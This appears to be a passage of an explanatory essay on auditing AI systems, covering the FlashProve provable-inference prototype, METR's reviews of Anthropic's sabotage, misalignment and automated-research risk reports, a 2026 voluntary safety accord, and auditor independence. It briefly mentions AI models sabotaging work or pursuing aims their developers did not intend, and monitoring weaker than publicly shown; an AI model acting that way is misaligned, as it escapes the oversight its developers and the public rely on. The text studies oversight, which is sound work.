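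Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built a prototype called FlashProve and released its code. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
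| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one high-end GPU |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Computing per GPU, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

A company could hardly do this for every message to a popular chatbot, but it looks more practical for decisions that are few and important. If an employer used the model to assess 2,000 applicants, with one request of 1,024 tokens for each, a single GPU could produce all the proofs in a little over five hours. The proofs would take up about 38 gigabytes, and an auditor could check them in nine and a half hours. Most hiring software uses far smaller models, which should need less computation to prove, though each type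 of model may need its own proof system.

The prototype is not ready to support a legal certificate. Its designers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that all three match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

If the auditor tested the model behind the same commitment, a valid proof shows that applicants' answers came from the audited model. It does not show that the model is fair, that the company entered each applicant's details correctly, or that a recruiter followed the model's recommendation. An employer could also apply a different cutoff after the model produced its scores and still have a valid proof for every score. Current regulations do not support proofs of this kind, according to the two-source paper.

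### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of the most advanced AI models offer a rare look at how access affects an outsider's conclusions. They cover catastrophic risk rather than fairness, but the reviewers, like fairness auditors, depend on the company for most of their evidence. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, under different terms.

| Review in 2026 | What METR could see | Control over publication |
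|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage risk | An unredacted report and other materials, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its own report |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions |
| November: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

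The March entry comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

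The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as security or privacy, but someone who carefully read only the public report could have found no error and still come away with too favourable a view.

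Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the internal report supported its conclusions, but they had no other evidence, so they could not check the report for omissions.

In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Because the two reviews covered different risks, nobody can say how much of this disagreement was due to the better access.

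The November terms were also better for readers, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but it allowed publication, including severe criticism. Still, when a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allows and can't tell what the others found. New York's bias audits have the same problem, because some employers paid for an audit and then withheld it.

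### Who hires and pays the auditor

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published a timetable in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out that timetable. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

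A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start a month before the standards they might audit against are due. This order is defensible if the companies want the auditors' advice while writing those standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether it is good enough.

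The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks. An honest auditor may lose the client to one who interprets vague rules more generously. The people who rely on the audit don't pay for it, so they have little influence over how lenient the auditor is.

Some contracts make auditors less dependent on the company they audit. Because pymetrics paid its auditors in advance, it could not withhold money over a bad result, although it still chose them and agreed on the scope with them. A regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every company and assigning the auditors itself. Companies could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and a badly chosen auditor would be harder to replace.

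An auditor can depend on a company in ways other than payment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards of financial auditing.

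The post responded to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so and compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

METR's reviews are evidence against the suspicion that it will not criticize Anthropic. In October, a month after the post appeared, it published harsh conclusions about the company, which could have vetoed them. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for an unwelcome finding, but an evaluator working at a company's invitation may have to consider whether its next report will make it lose the access it needs. Embedded evaluators could still learn far more than an outsider who reads a report, and they would be well placed to notice missing records.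 For the arrangement to resemble bank supervision, a law would have to guarantee their access and give someone other than the company the power to act on what they find.
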